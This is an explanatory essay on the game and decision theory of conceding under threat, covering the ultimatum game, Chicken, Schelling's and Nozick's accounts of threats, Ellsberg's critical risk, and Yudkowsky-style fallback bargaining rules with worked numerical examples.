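# Conceding under threat: how to give up part of a payoff without rewarding escalation

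## Why can giving in to a threat bring more threats?

Conceding under threat is a problem in game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and in decision theory, which studies what a single agent has reason to do. A threatener makes a demand and announces some harm that will follow if the target refuses. The target can give in and lose whatever the threatener asked for, or refuse and risk the harm. Carrying out the threat often hurts the threatener too. For example, a blackmailer who publishes the secret gets no money and may go to prison.

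Giving in to a threat can bring more threats when the threatener may return or others are watching, because threateners choose their targets partly by guessing who will give in. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an online essay, counts the incentive for others to extort the same target as the strongest side effect of giving in, which may be why so many people feel that one should never do it. There are also policies between giving in and refusing, under which the target concedes something but leaves the threatener worse off than a fair bargain would have. The case for such a policy depends on calculating the payoffs of the two simpler ones.

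### Utility, and ten dollars to divide

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The target of a threat needs expected utility because it seldom knows for sure what the threatener will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows where utilities can come from. Suppose someone would rather holiday in Cardiff than in Bangkok, and in Bangkok than in Amsterdam. We set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, then offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery ticket for Cardiff or Amsterdam. We vary the chance of Cardiff until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4, because the ticket's expected utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.

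The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. If we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok comes out at 4, and her preferences are the same as before. So nobody can compare two people's utilities without a further assumption. Two travellers might give identical answers about every lottery, even though one longs for Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. For small sums of money, it is common to assume that a dollar adds one unit of utility for everyone, which makes the comparison possible.

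*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) represents a negotiation as a graph of the utilities that two sides can reach together. Suppose Ann and Ben can share $10 if they agree on how to split it, and otherwise get nothing. With Ann's dollars on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical, the possible deals fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). The corner at (0, 0) is the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they reach no bargain. The sloping edge, where the shares add up to $10, is the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which neither side can gain unless the other loses. A deal that gave them $4 each and threw $2 away would lie inside the triangle, and both would do better with $5 each.

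The frontier doesn't determine how Ann and Ben should split the money, since $9 for Ann and $1 for Ben is on it, and so is $5 each. If utility rises linearly with money, Nash's answer is that both should make the same money profit, measured from the disagreement point. On that view, the fair point, meaning the outcome on the frontier that an agent regards as the fair bargain, is $5 each. In a classroom exercise from Housman's *The Bargaining Problem* (2025), two students divide $10 and a bag of chocolate, but if they fail to agree, student A gets $4 and student B gets nothing. Leaving out the chocolate, agreement is worth $6 more in total than failure, so equal profits of $3 would give A $7 and B $3.

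### The ultimatum game

The ultimatum game strips bargaining down to one offer and one reply. A proposer offers the responder some part of $10. If she accepts, she gets the offer and he keeps the rest. If she rejects it, both get nothing, and there is no second round. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, solves the game by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first. Once an offer of $1 is on the table, the responder chooses between $1 and nothing, so she accepts, and the same goes for any other positive amount. The proposer can foresee this and offers as little as he can. If offers come in whole dollars, the responder gets $1 at best. (People in laboratories behave otherwise, and Zwick and Mak, in *Gaming with Fairness*, report that responders frequently turn down offers of less than half.)

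This reasoning is correct if the way the responder chooses doesn't affect the offer, but often it does. Suppose the proposer knows, from her past dealings or because she has convinced him, that she rejects everything below $5. He then gets $5 if he offers $5 and nothing if he offers less, so he offers $5. Similarly, a responder whom everyone knows to accept $1 will get offers of $1. Osborne mentions that people may reject very small offers for a similar reason, since they deal with one another repeatedly in daily life and benefit from a reputation for refusing.

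Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, makes the point for agents that can read each other's program code. If an agent is willing to accept a lopsided deal, others will offer it only that deal. Its policy is exploitable, meaning that an opponent does better by demanding more than the fair point gives it. Against the responder who accepts $1, a proposer who keeps $9 gets $4 more than one who proposes an equal split.

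Refusing everything below $5 is not exploitable, but it has a weakness when the proposer does not adapt. Suppose he offers $1 to everyone, out of stubbornness or because he knows nothing about the responder. Her earnings are then as follows.

| Responder's policy | Proposer who adapts | Proposer who always offers $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any positive offer | $1 | $1 |
| Refuse everything below $5 | $5 | $0 |

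Which policy earns more depends on the mix of proposers. If a share q of them adapt, refusing brings in 5q dollars on average and accepting brings in 1, so refusing is better once more than a fifth of them adapt. If the stubborn proposers are less greedy and offer $4, a responder who accepts everything averages q + 4(1 − q) dollars, and refusing is better only if more than half of the proposers adapt. So refusing every unfair offer loses the most money against people whose offers are nearly fair, some of whom may simply have a different idea of what fair is.

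### Chicken

In the ultimatum game, a failed bargain leaves both sides with nothing. Many threats end in something much worse, and the standard model for these is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In each cell, the first number is driver A's utility and the second is driver B's.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
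| A goes straight | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

If B is sure that A will go straight, B should swerve, because B loses 1 by swerving and 100 by going straight. But if A is sure that B will swerve, A gets 5 by going straight and 0 by swerving, so B's readiness to swerve is A's only reason to go straight. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed. There are therefore two outcomes in which one driver swerves and neither could gain by changing course alone, and the payoffs in the table don't determine which one will occur.

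In the game of chicken, a threat not to swerve works if the other driver believes it. A driver can make the threat believable through commitment, a step that binds an agent to a later action whether or not that action is in its interest when the time comes. The usual example is a driver who visibly disables the steering wheel.

A driver with a firm reputation for never swerving gains 5 against each opponent who adapts and loses 100 against each one who goes straight regardless. If a share p of opponents never adapt, the driver's average payoff is 5(1 − p) − 100p, or 5 − 105p. A driver with a reputation for always swerving gets −1 every time, so never swerving is the better policy only while p stays below 6/105, a little under 6 percent. In the ultimatum game, with stubborn offers of $1, refusal remained the better policy even if nearly four fifths of proposers never adapted. The worse the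 conflict is relative to the concession, the smaller the share of unresponsive opponents needed to make refusal the worse policy.

### The best act and the best policy

In both games, giving in looks sensible as a single choice, but much less so given what others will do once they learn of it. An act is what an agent does once, in the situation it is in. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every situation the agent might observe, and others can predict a policy and plan around it.

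Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give a case in which the best act violates the best policy. A researcher has written a computer virus that would crash a market and cost both the researcher and a wealthy trading program at least $150 million. Once the virus is released, only a payment of $100 million from the program within a day can stop it. The researcher dislikes risk, has obtained the program's source code, and will release the virus only on becoming quite sure that the program will pay. After the release, paying is the best act, because it loses $100 million and refusing loses at least $150 million. But the best policy is to refuse, because the researcher won't release the virus against a program that would refuse, and that program loses nothing. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Soares, has a version with a higher ratio of damage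 to payment, in which the target must send a blackmailer $1,000 or suffer $1,000,000 in damage when an incriminating secret comes out.

Both stories assume a threatener who predicts the target perfectly, and so never threatens a refuser. Soares and Fallenstein adopt this assumption for simplicity and point out that partial predictability can create problems of the same kind. The degree of predictability still matters a great deal. Suppose paying costs c and the threatened harm costs d, and that payers receive threats with probability r and refusers with a smaller probability e. A payer then loses rc on average and a refuser loses ed, so refusing is the better policy when e/r is less than c/d. For the virus, if the harm is valued at $150 million, c/d is 2/3, so refusing is better as long as refusers are threatened less than two thirds as often as payers. For the incriminating secret, c/d is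 1/1,000, so refusing loses its advantage if refusers receive even one letter for every thousand that an equal number of payers receive.

Economists distinguish between judging a choice ex ante, before knowing what the other side has chosen, and ex post, after knowing it. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* illustrates the difference with a small game in which a challenger decides whether to enter. If the challenger stays out, the target gets 0. If the challenger enters, the target can fight, which leaves both at −2, or cave, which gives the challenger 1 and the target −1. Ex post, caving is better for the target than fighting. Ex ante, the target would do better to convince the challenger that it would fight, if it could, because the challenger would then stay out and the target would get 0.

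Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, made this conflict famous in economics by showing that a government that picks the best decision afresh each time can end up with a worse result than one that follows a rule. A textbook chapter on monetary policy, *Should Policy Be Conducted by Rule or by Discretion*, compares this to a president who has announced a policy of never negotiating with terrorists. Once they take hostages, the president is strongly tempted to negotiate. The terrorists know this beforehand, so they discount the announcement. The president lacks credibility, the degree to which others believe that an agent will carry out a threat or a refusal.

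Philosophers disagree about which of the two judgements a rational agent should act on. *Functional Decision Theory* argues that the target should refuse even after receiving the blackmail letter, because its choice settles what its decision procedure does in such cases, and the blackmailer has already based a prediction on that procedure. Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of the theory, holds the more traditional view that paying is better for the victim once blackmail is under way, and that this is one of the situations in which it would be better to be irrational. Both sides accept that a predictable refuser can do better than a predictable payer. *Functional Decision Theory* notes that even agents who would pay once the letter arrived would gladly buy a binding way to refuse if offered one early enough. The ex ante comparison therefore seems to be the right one on either view for anyone choosing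 a policy in advance, though the traditional view leaves the agent with the extra problem of sticking to its policy.

Before any threat is made, neither simple policy looks very attractive. Full concession invites threats from everyone who can predict it. Total refusal deters threateners who adapt to it, but brings the full harm of conflict whenever someone makes the threat anyway. It also punishes more than deterrence requires. A responder who turns down $4 of $10 gives up $4 to punish a proposer for wanting $1 more than half. Her refusal costs him $6, when a loss of slightly more than $1 would have been enough to make the demand a mistake.

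## When is a demand a threat, and when is it ordinary bargaining?

A target who means to refuse threats must be able to recognise them. This is hard because a mugger or a bank could say "pay, or I'll do something you won't like". *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as ordinary bargaining, since the two sides settle on a payment that leaves both better off than if the talks had failed.

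### Threats, warnings and promises

The usual test is based on the threatener's own incentives. The standard definition comes from the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), who wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* that to make a threat is to announce that one will do something if the other side doesn't comply, although one would plainly prefer not to do it when the time comes. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has but costs her $500. She says she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. If Bob refuses, pressing the button just loses her $500, and she would have no interest in pressing it if he had no way to pay. So she would press it only to influence him, and doing so would cost her money.

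A warning tells the other side what the speaker has reason to do anyway. In Schelling's example, a landowner who tells a trespasser he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them, but one who says he will shoot is making a threat. Schelling argues in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a firm saying it will cut its price if a competitor does is likewise only communicating its incentives. If the competitor holds off as a result, both firms benefit.

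Schelling argued that a threat doesn't have to hurt the target more than the threatener. For example, the driver of a new car can threaten to smash into an old one, and the threat works if the other driver believes it.

A promise is a pledge to do something the other side wants if it complies. *Credible Commitments* notes that a threat burdens its maker when it fails, while a promise does so when it succeeds. Most threats also contain a promise. Bob has no reason to send $1,000 unless he believes that Alice will then leave the button alone.

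An outside option is what an agent can get elsewhere if the talks fail, and it helps set the disagreement point. Mentioning an outside option is a warning. A seller who says "I have another buyer at $500" will sell to that buyer if the talks fail, whether or not saying so influences the other side.

The philosopher Robert Nozick drew the line in nearly the same place in his essay "Coercion" (1969). According to the course handout *Coercion* (2026), he counts a proposal as a threat if part of the proposer's reason for deciding on the harmful action is that it makes refusal less attractive to the target. Suppose an employer tells workers that the firm will close if they vote for a union. If he would rather stay open but has bound himself to closing, this is a threat. If he would close after such a vote anyway and only wants the workers to know, it is a warning. The case is disputed if he would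 close anyway but announces it to sway the vote. Nozick considered a similar case, in which a teacher tells a lazy student that he is going to fail. He saw no threat there, because the teacher's wish to influence the student explains the announcement but not the failing grade. That seems right for the workers too, since ignoring the employer's announcement won't keep the firm open if they vote for a union.

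The handout also describes an employer who doesn't care whether the firm closes and chooses closure as the consequence of refusal to frighten the workers. This is a threat under Nozick's condition, even though the employer loses nothing by carrying it out. If workers are known to ignore such announcements, he has no reason to make one, but if he makes one anyway, they can't count on him to back down.

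### Worse off than what?

A threat, unlike an offer, is supposed to make its target worse off than in some comparison situation, which philosophers call the baseline. Nozick's baseline was the normal or expected course of events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* applies this to a robber and a salesman. People who keep their valuables normally come to no harm, so the robber's proposal makes refusal worse than normal. People who don't pay for a holiday normally don't get one, so a customer who turns down the salesman is no worse off than normal.

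Hillel Steiner turned the comparison into an ordering, which *Coercive Offers* reports and criticises. Let a be the value to the target of complying with the proposal, b the value of refusing it, and n the value of what would have happened without it. The proposal is an offer if a > b = n, a threat if n > a > b, and a mixture that philosophers call a throffer if a > n > b. In Alice's case n is $10,000, a is $9,000 and b is zero, so her proposal is a threat. *Coercive Offers* objects that a proposal can still be an offer when it is so poor that the target prefers to decline it, which makes b greater than a. That flaw looks easy to repair, but finding n is harder.

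In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to spare him if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave has learned to expect, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. Nozick said that when these two baselines differ, we should use the one the target prefers, which here is the moral one. Alan Wertheimer always used a moral baseline. On his account, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the target worse off than he ought to be, which usually means that the proposer would violate his rights. The proposal coerces only if the target also has no reasonable choice but to give in.

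Other baselines have problems too. Michael Gorr wanted the target's preferences to decide the baseline in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that firing a shirker would then count as coercion, because workers would like to be paid for doing nothing. A companion handout, also titled *Coercion* (2026), gives Harry Frankfurt's objection to Nozick. A merchant who raises his prices makes customers worse off than they are used to being, but he has only made a poorer offer. Frankfurt instead proposed a "subtraction baseline", which leaves out the proposer's own contribution.

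In politics, each side tends to pick the baseline that suits it. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, an online essay, attributes much of the difficulty of recognising extortion to disagreements about the baseline. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans assumed that the baseline was a Cuba without nuclear missiles. A Soviet official could have replied that American missiles were already in Turkey.

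The moral baseline suits someone judging whether the target was wronged or should be blamed for giving in. A target choosing a policy needs a different baseline, which is what the other party would do if it were certain that the target would never give in. Refusal can prevent the harm only if the other party would then leave the target alone. *Semi open thread blackmail*, an online discussion, suggests imagining that the target is a rock. A seller who threatens to paint a customer's car green would have no motive to do so if the customer were a rock. The same discussion concedes that we still have to define the rock, which is much like choosing a disagreement point. For instance, the rock could be one that had already ordered the car or one that had never come into the shop.

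### Hard cases

A bank has lent $200,000 against a house and says it will repossess the house if the payments stop. If the house would sell for $190,000, repossession gets the bank most of its money back, so the bank would repossess even if doing so influenced no one. This is a warning, and a borrower who treats it as blackmail and stops paying loses the house. But if the house would sell for only $120,000 and the borrower could still repay $150,000, repossession costs the bank $30,000 compared with accepting the repayment. Its likely motive is then to influence this borrower or others who are watching, so the incentive test counts the demand as a threat. Under Wertheimer's test it would probably still not be a threat, because the borrower agreed to the terms and the bank violates no right by enforcing them.

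Suppose robbers tell a village to hand over 50 of its 100 sacks of grain, or they will kill the villagers and take everything. If the robbers would lose the equivalent of 60 sacks in dead and wounded, they would still gain 40 by attacking. They would attack even a village that could never be persuaded to give in, so the attack is an outside option, however monstrous. If they would lose the equivalent of 120 sacks, attacking would leave them 20 worse off, and the demand is a threat that a reputation for refusing might have prevented. The villagers can't easily see how much the robbers would lose, and weaker robbers will try to look like stronger ones. However, the villagers may be able to increase those losses. A wall that raises them from 60 sacks to 120 turns the outside option into a threat, and refusing makes sense only then.

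**Taxes.** A state that spends $20,000 prosecuting someone over $5,000 of unpaid tax is losing money to influence taxpayers, so its threat to prosecute counts as a threat by the incentive test. Schelling counted most of society's threats to prosecute crimes as real threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that people accept such threats as legitimate when the average person is better off because the practice exists. Its example is laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency, which are technically extortion if a selfish person would otherwise walk past. So identifying a threat doesn't settle whether to refuse it. One person who refuses to pay tax is also unlikely to deter the state, because a state that collects from millions of people won't exempt one of them for being stubborn.

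**An agent that has altered itself.** Suppose that before approaching Bob, Alice has her preferences changed so that she would enjoy pressing the button enough to outweigh the $500 it costs. If Bob refuses, she will now press it gladly. One of Schelling's examples is giving the authority to punish to sadists. He concluded that a commitment made before the announcement changes the true incentives, so the announcement is in effect a warning. That is correct when Alice makes her demand, but she altered herself in order to get paid, and would have had no reason to if she had expected Bob to refuse. A target who wants to discourage such alterations therefore has to apply the test to the decision to alter as well, and treat the demand as a threat. If Alice had always enjoyed destroying money, the same refusal would prevent nothing, and Bob may not be able to tell the two cases apart.

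### Ellsberg's critical risk

Even when a demand is clearly a threat, the target doesn't know whether the threatener will carry it out. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, models this uncertainty. The target can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the result or punish. The critical risk is the probability of punishment at which the target is indifferent between complying and resisting.

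Write R for the target's utility from resisting without punishment, C for its utility from complying, and P for its utility from resisting and suffering the punishment. If the probability of punishment is p, resisting has an expected utility of (1 − p)R + pP. Setting this equal to C and solving for p gives the critical risk:

p* = (R − C) / (R − P)

The critical risk is the loss from complying divided by the harm from punishment. The lecture describes a New York bank teller who gave an elderly woman $3,420 after reading her note, which said she would throw a glass of acid in his face unless he filled a bag with money. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* gives the teller losses of 0 for resisting successfully, 20 for complying and 100 for resisting and getting hurt. The critical risk is then 20/100, so the teller should pay if he thinks the chance that she will throw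 the acid is greater than one fifth.

The critical risk rises with the size of the demand. When Alice asks Bob for $1,000 of his $10,000, his critical risk is 10 percent. If she asked for $5,000, it would be 50 percent, and she would have to be far more convincing. The result doesn't depend on the zero or unit of Bob's utility scale, because both cancel out, and it doesn't require comparing his utility with Alice's.

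To succeed, a threatener has to raise the risk that the target perceives above the critical risk. Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat plausible: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, making the target unsure what would be rational, and seeming (or being) irrational. A threatener can also lower the critical risk. Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, used this idea to explain why American pressure succeeded against the Soviet Union over Cuba and failed against North Vietnam. The Soviets could remove their missiles without endangering their regime, and the Americans privately told them that the missiles in Turkey would go too, which reduced what they would lose by complying. North Vietnam's critical risk looked much higher and the risk it actually faced looked much lower, and the United States could do very little to change either.

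The threatener may inflict the same harm even after the target complies. If the probability of this is s, complying is better only when p − s exceeds the critical risk. A teller who put the probability of the acid at 50 percent if he refused and 40 percent if he paid should have kept the money.

The critical risk applies once a threat has been made, but a policy of paying or refusing also affects how many threats arrive. If refusers receive half as many threats as payers, a policy of refusal loses less on average as long as the probability of punishment is below twice the critical risk. For Bob and the $1,000 demand, that means below 20 percent.

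### The cost of refusing an outside option

When the other party has an outside option, neither part of this calculation favours refusal. That party will almost certainly take the option, and a reputation for refusing won't make this less likely. Suppose a tenant would pay up to $1,300 a month for a flat and thinks $900 is fair. The landlord asks for $1,000 because another applicant has offered it. Paying costs her $100 compared with the rent she wanted, and losing the flat costs her $400, so her critical risk is one quarter. The landlord is practically certain to let the flat to the other applicant if she refuses. If she does so on the principle of never giving in to threats, she loses a home that was worth $300 a month more to her than its rent, and he loses nothing. The next landlord with an applicant at $1,000 will treat her the same way, even if he knows she refuses on principle.

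Now suppose the landlord asks for $1,250 and swears that he would sooner take $1,000 from the other applicant than $1,150 from her. Doing so would cost him $150 a month, and his only reason to do it is to influence what she pays. His outside option justifies the first $1,000 of his demand, and a threat supports the other $250. But if she vows to walk away from anything above $1,150, even though she would rather pay $1,250 than lose the flat, she is also making a threat by Schelling's definition, because she too is acting against her own interest to influence the price. *Extortion and trade negotiations* accepts this and notes that one can extort fair treatment from someone. The tenant can use the definition to work out which part of the rent is open to pressure, but she also needs a view of what would be fair to decide how much of that part to resist.

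## How can an agent accept a worse deal without rewarding the demand?

Once a target has decided which part of a demand to resist, it can often do better than refusing outright. It can accept a deal that is worse for itself than the fair one, as long as the other side also gets less than it would from the fair deal. Yudkowsky proposed this rule in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* and explained it with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

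### A four-round Prisoner's Dilemma

In Yudkowsky's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5. They play four rounds, and because each can read the other's program code, they can reach binding agreements without an outside enforcer. If both defect in every round, their totals are (8, 8), with the target's total first. This is the disagreement point. If both cooperate in every round, their totals are (12, 12), which the target regards as the fair point.

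Suppose the opponent offers to cooperate in three rounds if the target cooperates in all four. The target would get 3 × 3 + 0 = 9 and the opponent 3 × 3 + 5 = 14. If the target refuses, both defect in every round and get 8 each. The target would gain 1 by accepting, but doing so would make it exploitable, so it should refuse.

Suppose the opponent sincerely believes that (12, 12) favours the target and that about (11, 13) would be fair. (The game doesn't quite allow this, since the opponent can average at most 12⅔ when the target averages 11, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Accepting (11, 13) would reward the opponent for its idea of fairness, whether or not the idea was sincere. Yudkowsky suggests that the target can safely accept something like (10, 11) instead. Both sides do better than they would by defecting throughout, but the opponent gets 1 less than if it had agreed to (12,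 12), so it gains nothing by having an unusual idea of fairness. The opponent can likewise accept the deal, because the target gets 1 less than the 11 that the opponent thought was fair.

No fixed plan for the four rounds yields exactly (10, 11), but a lottery over plans can yield it on average. For example, the players could cooperate throughout with 45 percent probability, follow the (9, 14) plan with 20 percent probability, and otherwise defect throughout.

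The rule compares the opponent's payoff only with what that opponent would have got at the fair point, so it doesn't require a common scale for different agents' utilities. Multiplying all the opponent's utilities by ten would turn 11 and 12 into 110 and 120, and the first would still be smaller. Choosing the fair point is a separate problem, which Yudkowsky set aside by assuming that some solution was available.

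He also suggested that, if bargaining fails, an agent should end up below the disagreement point only if its opponent does too. This rules out giving in to blackmail. In the earlier example of Alice and her button, any payment from Bob leaves her with more than the $10,000 she would have had without threatening him. The rule would allow a payment only if the threat had cost her something to make. If she had spent $300 building the button, Bob could pay her $299 and she would still be a dollar worse off.

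### A list of fallback offers

To apply the rule, the target can draw up a list of deals that starts at the fair point and gets worse for both sides with each step. Yudkowsky's example begins with (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), so each step lowers the target's payoff by 2 and the opponent's by 1. The target can lose more than the opponent, as long as the opponent also loses at each step. If the deals become too lopsided, the target can end the list well above the disagreement point and refuse anything worse.

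Suppose Ann and Ben again have $10 to divide. Ann thinks $5 each is fair. Ben thinks he should get $6, perhaps because he found the money. Each has a list with steps in the same proportion as Yudkowsky's.

| Ann's list | Ben's list |
|---|---|
| Ann $5, Ben $5 | Ann $4, Ben $6 |
| Ann $4, Ben $4.50 | Ann $3.50, Ben $5 |
| Ann $3, Ben $4 | Ann $3, Ben $4 |

They agree on $3 for Ann and $4 for Ben, and the remaining $3 is wasted. This is well below the Pareto frontier, but much better for both of them, since they would get nothing if they refused each other's fair points.

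A reader of Yudkowsky's post generalised the list to a function that takes an agent's payoff and returns the most that agent will let the other side have. The function has to be increasing, so that whenever Ann gets less, Ben's maximum falls too. Let a and b be the amounts Ann and Ben get. Ann's list becomes b = 5 − ½(5 − a), and Ben's becomes a = 4 − ½(6 − b). They settle on the highest point where the two lines cross. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a = 3, and so b = 4.

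If Ben claimed that $7 was fair for him, the lines would cross at $1 for Ann and $3 for Ben. With these lists, every extra dollar he claims costs him a dollar, so he would do best by agreeing to an equal split and taking $5. Ann would also lose by claiming more. She could get $4 instead of $3 against Ben by adopting his view of fairness, but others could then exploit her. She also has to set her list regardless of how strongly the other side objects to it. If she relaxed it whenever someone seemed indignant, people could gain by seeming indignant.

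### Armstrong's variant

Stuart Armstrong, another researcher in the same online community, proposed a variant that wastes less. Each side gets what the other thinks is fair for it. Ann gets $4 because Ben thinks that is fair for her, and Ben gets $5 because Ann thinks that is fair for him. Only $1 is lost, and each gets $1 more than with the two lists above.

In this variant, nobody can gain by overclaiming, because Ben's claim determines only what Ann gets. The variant is also a limiting case of the lists. Ann's penalty rate is the amount by which she lowers Ben's maximum for each dollar she falls short. It was 50 cents in the example above, and it is zero in Armstrong's variant. Even agents who start with lists have some reason to move towards zero. If Ben keeps his list and Ann drops her penalty, the deal moves to $3.50 for Ann and $5 for Ben. Both do better, because her penalty was making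 Ben poorer and his list made her poorer in response.

But Ben doesn't lose by overclaiming either. He gets $5 whether he says that his fair share is $6 or the whole $10, but if he says $10, Ann gets nothing. He might do this out of malice or carelessness, or ask her for a dollar on the side in exchange for claiming less. He would also claim the whole $10 if he were one of the "pirates" described by a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, who care first about their own payoff but, when two outcomes are equally good for them, choose the one that is worse for the other side.

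The commenter proposed bringing back a small penalty. At a rate of 1 cent per dollar, claiming the whole $10 would cost the pirate 5 cents. That is enough to stop someone who puts his own payoff first, but not someone who enjoys the other side's losses. If Ben would give up 5 cents to make Ann a dollar poorer, she has to set her penalty rate above 5 cents per dollar.

Akin (2012) makes a similar distinction in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* for players who repeat the game indefinitely and care about their average payoff. He considers plans that have a player cooperate after every round in which both players cooperated. If such a plan is "of Nash type", no opponent can average more than the payoff from mutual cooperation, but an opponent may be able to average that much while the player using the plan gets less. If the plan is "good", an opponent can average that much only if the player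 does too.

Under Yudkowsky's payoffs, a small change in how often the target cooperates can determine whether the opponent has a reason to cooperate. Suppose the target defects after any round in which only the opponent defected, and cooperates half the time after mutual defection. If the opponent always defects, the target will cooperate in one round out of three on average. The opponent will average (5 + 2 + 2)/3 = 3, the same as it would get by cooperating, while the target averages only 4/3. If the target cooperates only 40 percent of the time after mutual defection, the opponent's average from always defecting falls to about 2.86, so it does better by cooperating.

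A tiny penalty may still be too small if some people give in, as Yudkowsky argued in the discussion. Suppose a share q of the people Ben meets are pushovers who would let him keep $6, and the rest use Ann's rule with a penalty rate of s. Ben is now an opportunist with no list of his own, who insists that the other person get only $4. Compared with asking for an equal split, he gains $1 from each pushover and loses s dollars with everyone else, so with no penalty, even one pushover makes overclaiming worthwhile. Overclaiming is a mistake only if s(1 − q) > q, or s > q/(1 − q). If one person in ten is a pushover, the penalty rate has to be above 11 cents.

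The commenter who described the pirates thought the penalty was itself a kind of blackmail, but a clear exception to the usual case for refusing, because the other side loses nothing by complying. This seems right when Ben is an opportunist. If he sincerely thinks he deserves $6, complying means giving up what he regards as a fair claim, and he could say the same about Ann. The commenter also expected penalties to shrink towards zero among agents who could fully verify one another's decision procedures.

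### Garrabrant's fair sets

With two people and $10, it is easy to see where the lists meet. In a more complicated game, it isn't obvious that there is an outcome everyone would accept. In *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon developed a formal version of Yudkowsky's idea that deals with this problem.

Each player chooses probabilities for its possible actions, and an outcome r consists of everyone's choices. Player i has a fair set Fᵢ, containing the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. This set may include outcomes in which player i exploits others. The bargaining procedure takes the outcomes that are in everyone's fair set and picks one that is Pareto optimal among them.

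For this to work, each fair set Fᵢ must come from a rule fᵢ that takes any outcome r and returns the choices that player i would consider acceptable for itself, given what everyone is doing. The outcome r is in Fᵢ exactly when player i's actual choice is one of these. The rule must always return at least one choice, so a player must always have some way to avoid being exploited, whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can usually do this by cooperating less. Any mixture of two acceptable choices must also be acceptable, and the rule must have a closed graph, a form of continuity which ensures that the limit of a sequence of acceptable choices is acceptable too.

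Together, the players' rules define a map from each outcome to all the outcomes in which every player makes an acceptable choice in response. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this map has at least one fixed point, an outcome that is among its own acceptable responses. Each player's choice in that outcome is acceptable to that player given the others' choices, so the outcome is in every fair set. We can find a Pareto optimal one by taking the mutually fair outcomes that are best for player 1, then the best of those for player 2, and so on. The continuity condition ensures that there is a best one at each step.

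An example in *Cooperative Oracles* shows the loss this causes. Two players cooperate with probabilities p and q. Cooperating lowers a player's own utility by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so their utilities are 2q − p and 2p − q. If both always cooperate, each gets 1. But each player thinks it should cooperate only 90 percent of the time while the other always does. Player 1 therefore thinks it should get 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 and player 2 should get 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, while player 2 thinks the reverse.

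Each player also requires the other to lose 0.1 for every unit by which it falls short of 1.1 itself. Writing U₁ and U₂ for the two utilities, player 1 accepts an outcome if

0.8 − U₂ ≥ 0.1(1.1 − U₁)

This means p can be at most (40q + 23)/70. Player 2's condition is the same with p and q exchanged. The best outcome that satisfies both has p = q, so 70p = 40p + 23, and p = 23/30. Each player's utility is 2p − p = p, or about 0.77. We can check this against the original condition. Player 2 is about 0.033 short of 0.8, and player 1 is about 0.33 short of 1.1, which is ten times as much.

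Each player therefore loses about 0.23 compared with full cooperation. Armstrong's variant would have given each player 0.8, so 0.2 of the loss comes from the disagreement and only 0.033 from the penalty.

The formula also shows why Yudkowsky's condition for failed bargaining matters. If player 2 always defects, q is zero, and player 1 still counts an outcome as fair when player 1 cooperates up to 23/70 of the time. That could leave player 1 with −0.33 and player 2 with 0.66, whereas mutual defection would give each zero. Player 2 gets less than the 0.8 available at player 1's fair point, but still gains at player 1's expense. A target facing someone who won't cooperate at all would need to add Yudkowsky's condition to its fair set.

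The procedure also chooses arbitrarily between Pareto optimal outcomes in some cases. If player 2 always cooperates and regards every such outcome as fair, while player 1 only insists on not getting less than player 2, then player 1 may cooperate always, never or anything in between. A later part of *Cooperative Oracles* adds a bystander who has no actions and whose utility is the negative of the other two players' total. Any increase in that total now hurts the bystander, so every outcome becomes Pareto optimal, and two players who insist only on equal treatment might always defect. The same part generalises the procedure to deal with such bystanders.

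### The price of deterrence

When both sides are sincere, the surplus they destroy is a pure loss, because nobody needs deterring. But Ann can't tell a sincere Ben from an opportunist, so she has to apply the same list to both. The table shows what happens when Ann thinks $5 each is fair, Ben thinks he should get $6, and both use the same penalty rate. The last column gives the share of pushovers above which an opportunist would profit from overclaiming.

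| Penalty per dollar | Ann gets | Ben gets | Lost | Overclaiming pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.00 | $5.00 | $1.00 | 0% |
| 10 cents | $3.89 | $4.89 | $1.22 | 9% |
| 25 cents | $3.67 | $4.67 | $1.67 | 20% |
| 50 cents | $3.00 | $4.00 | $3.00 | 33% |

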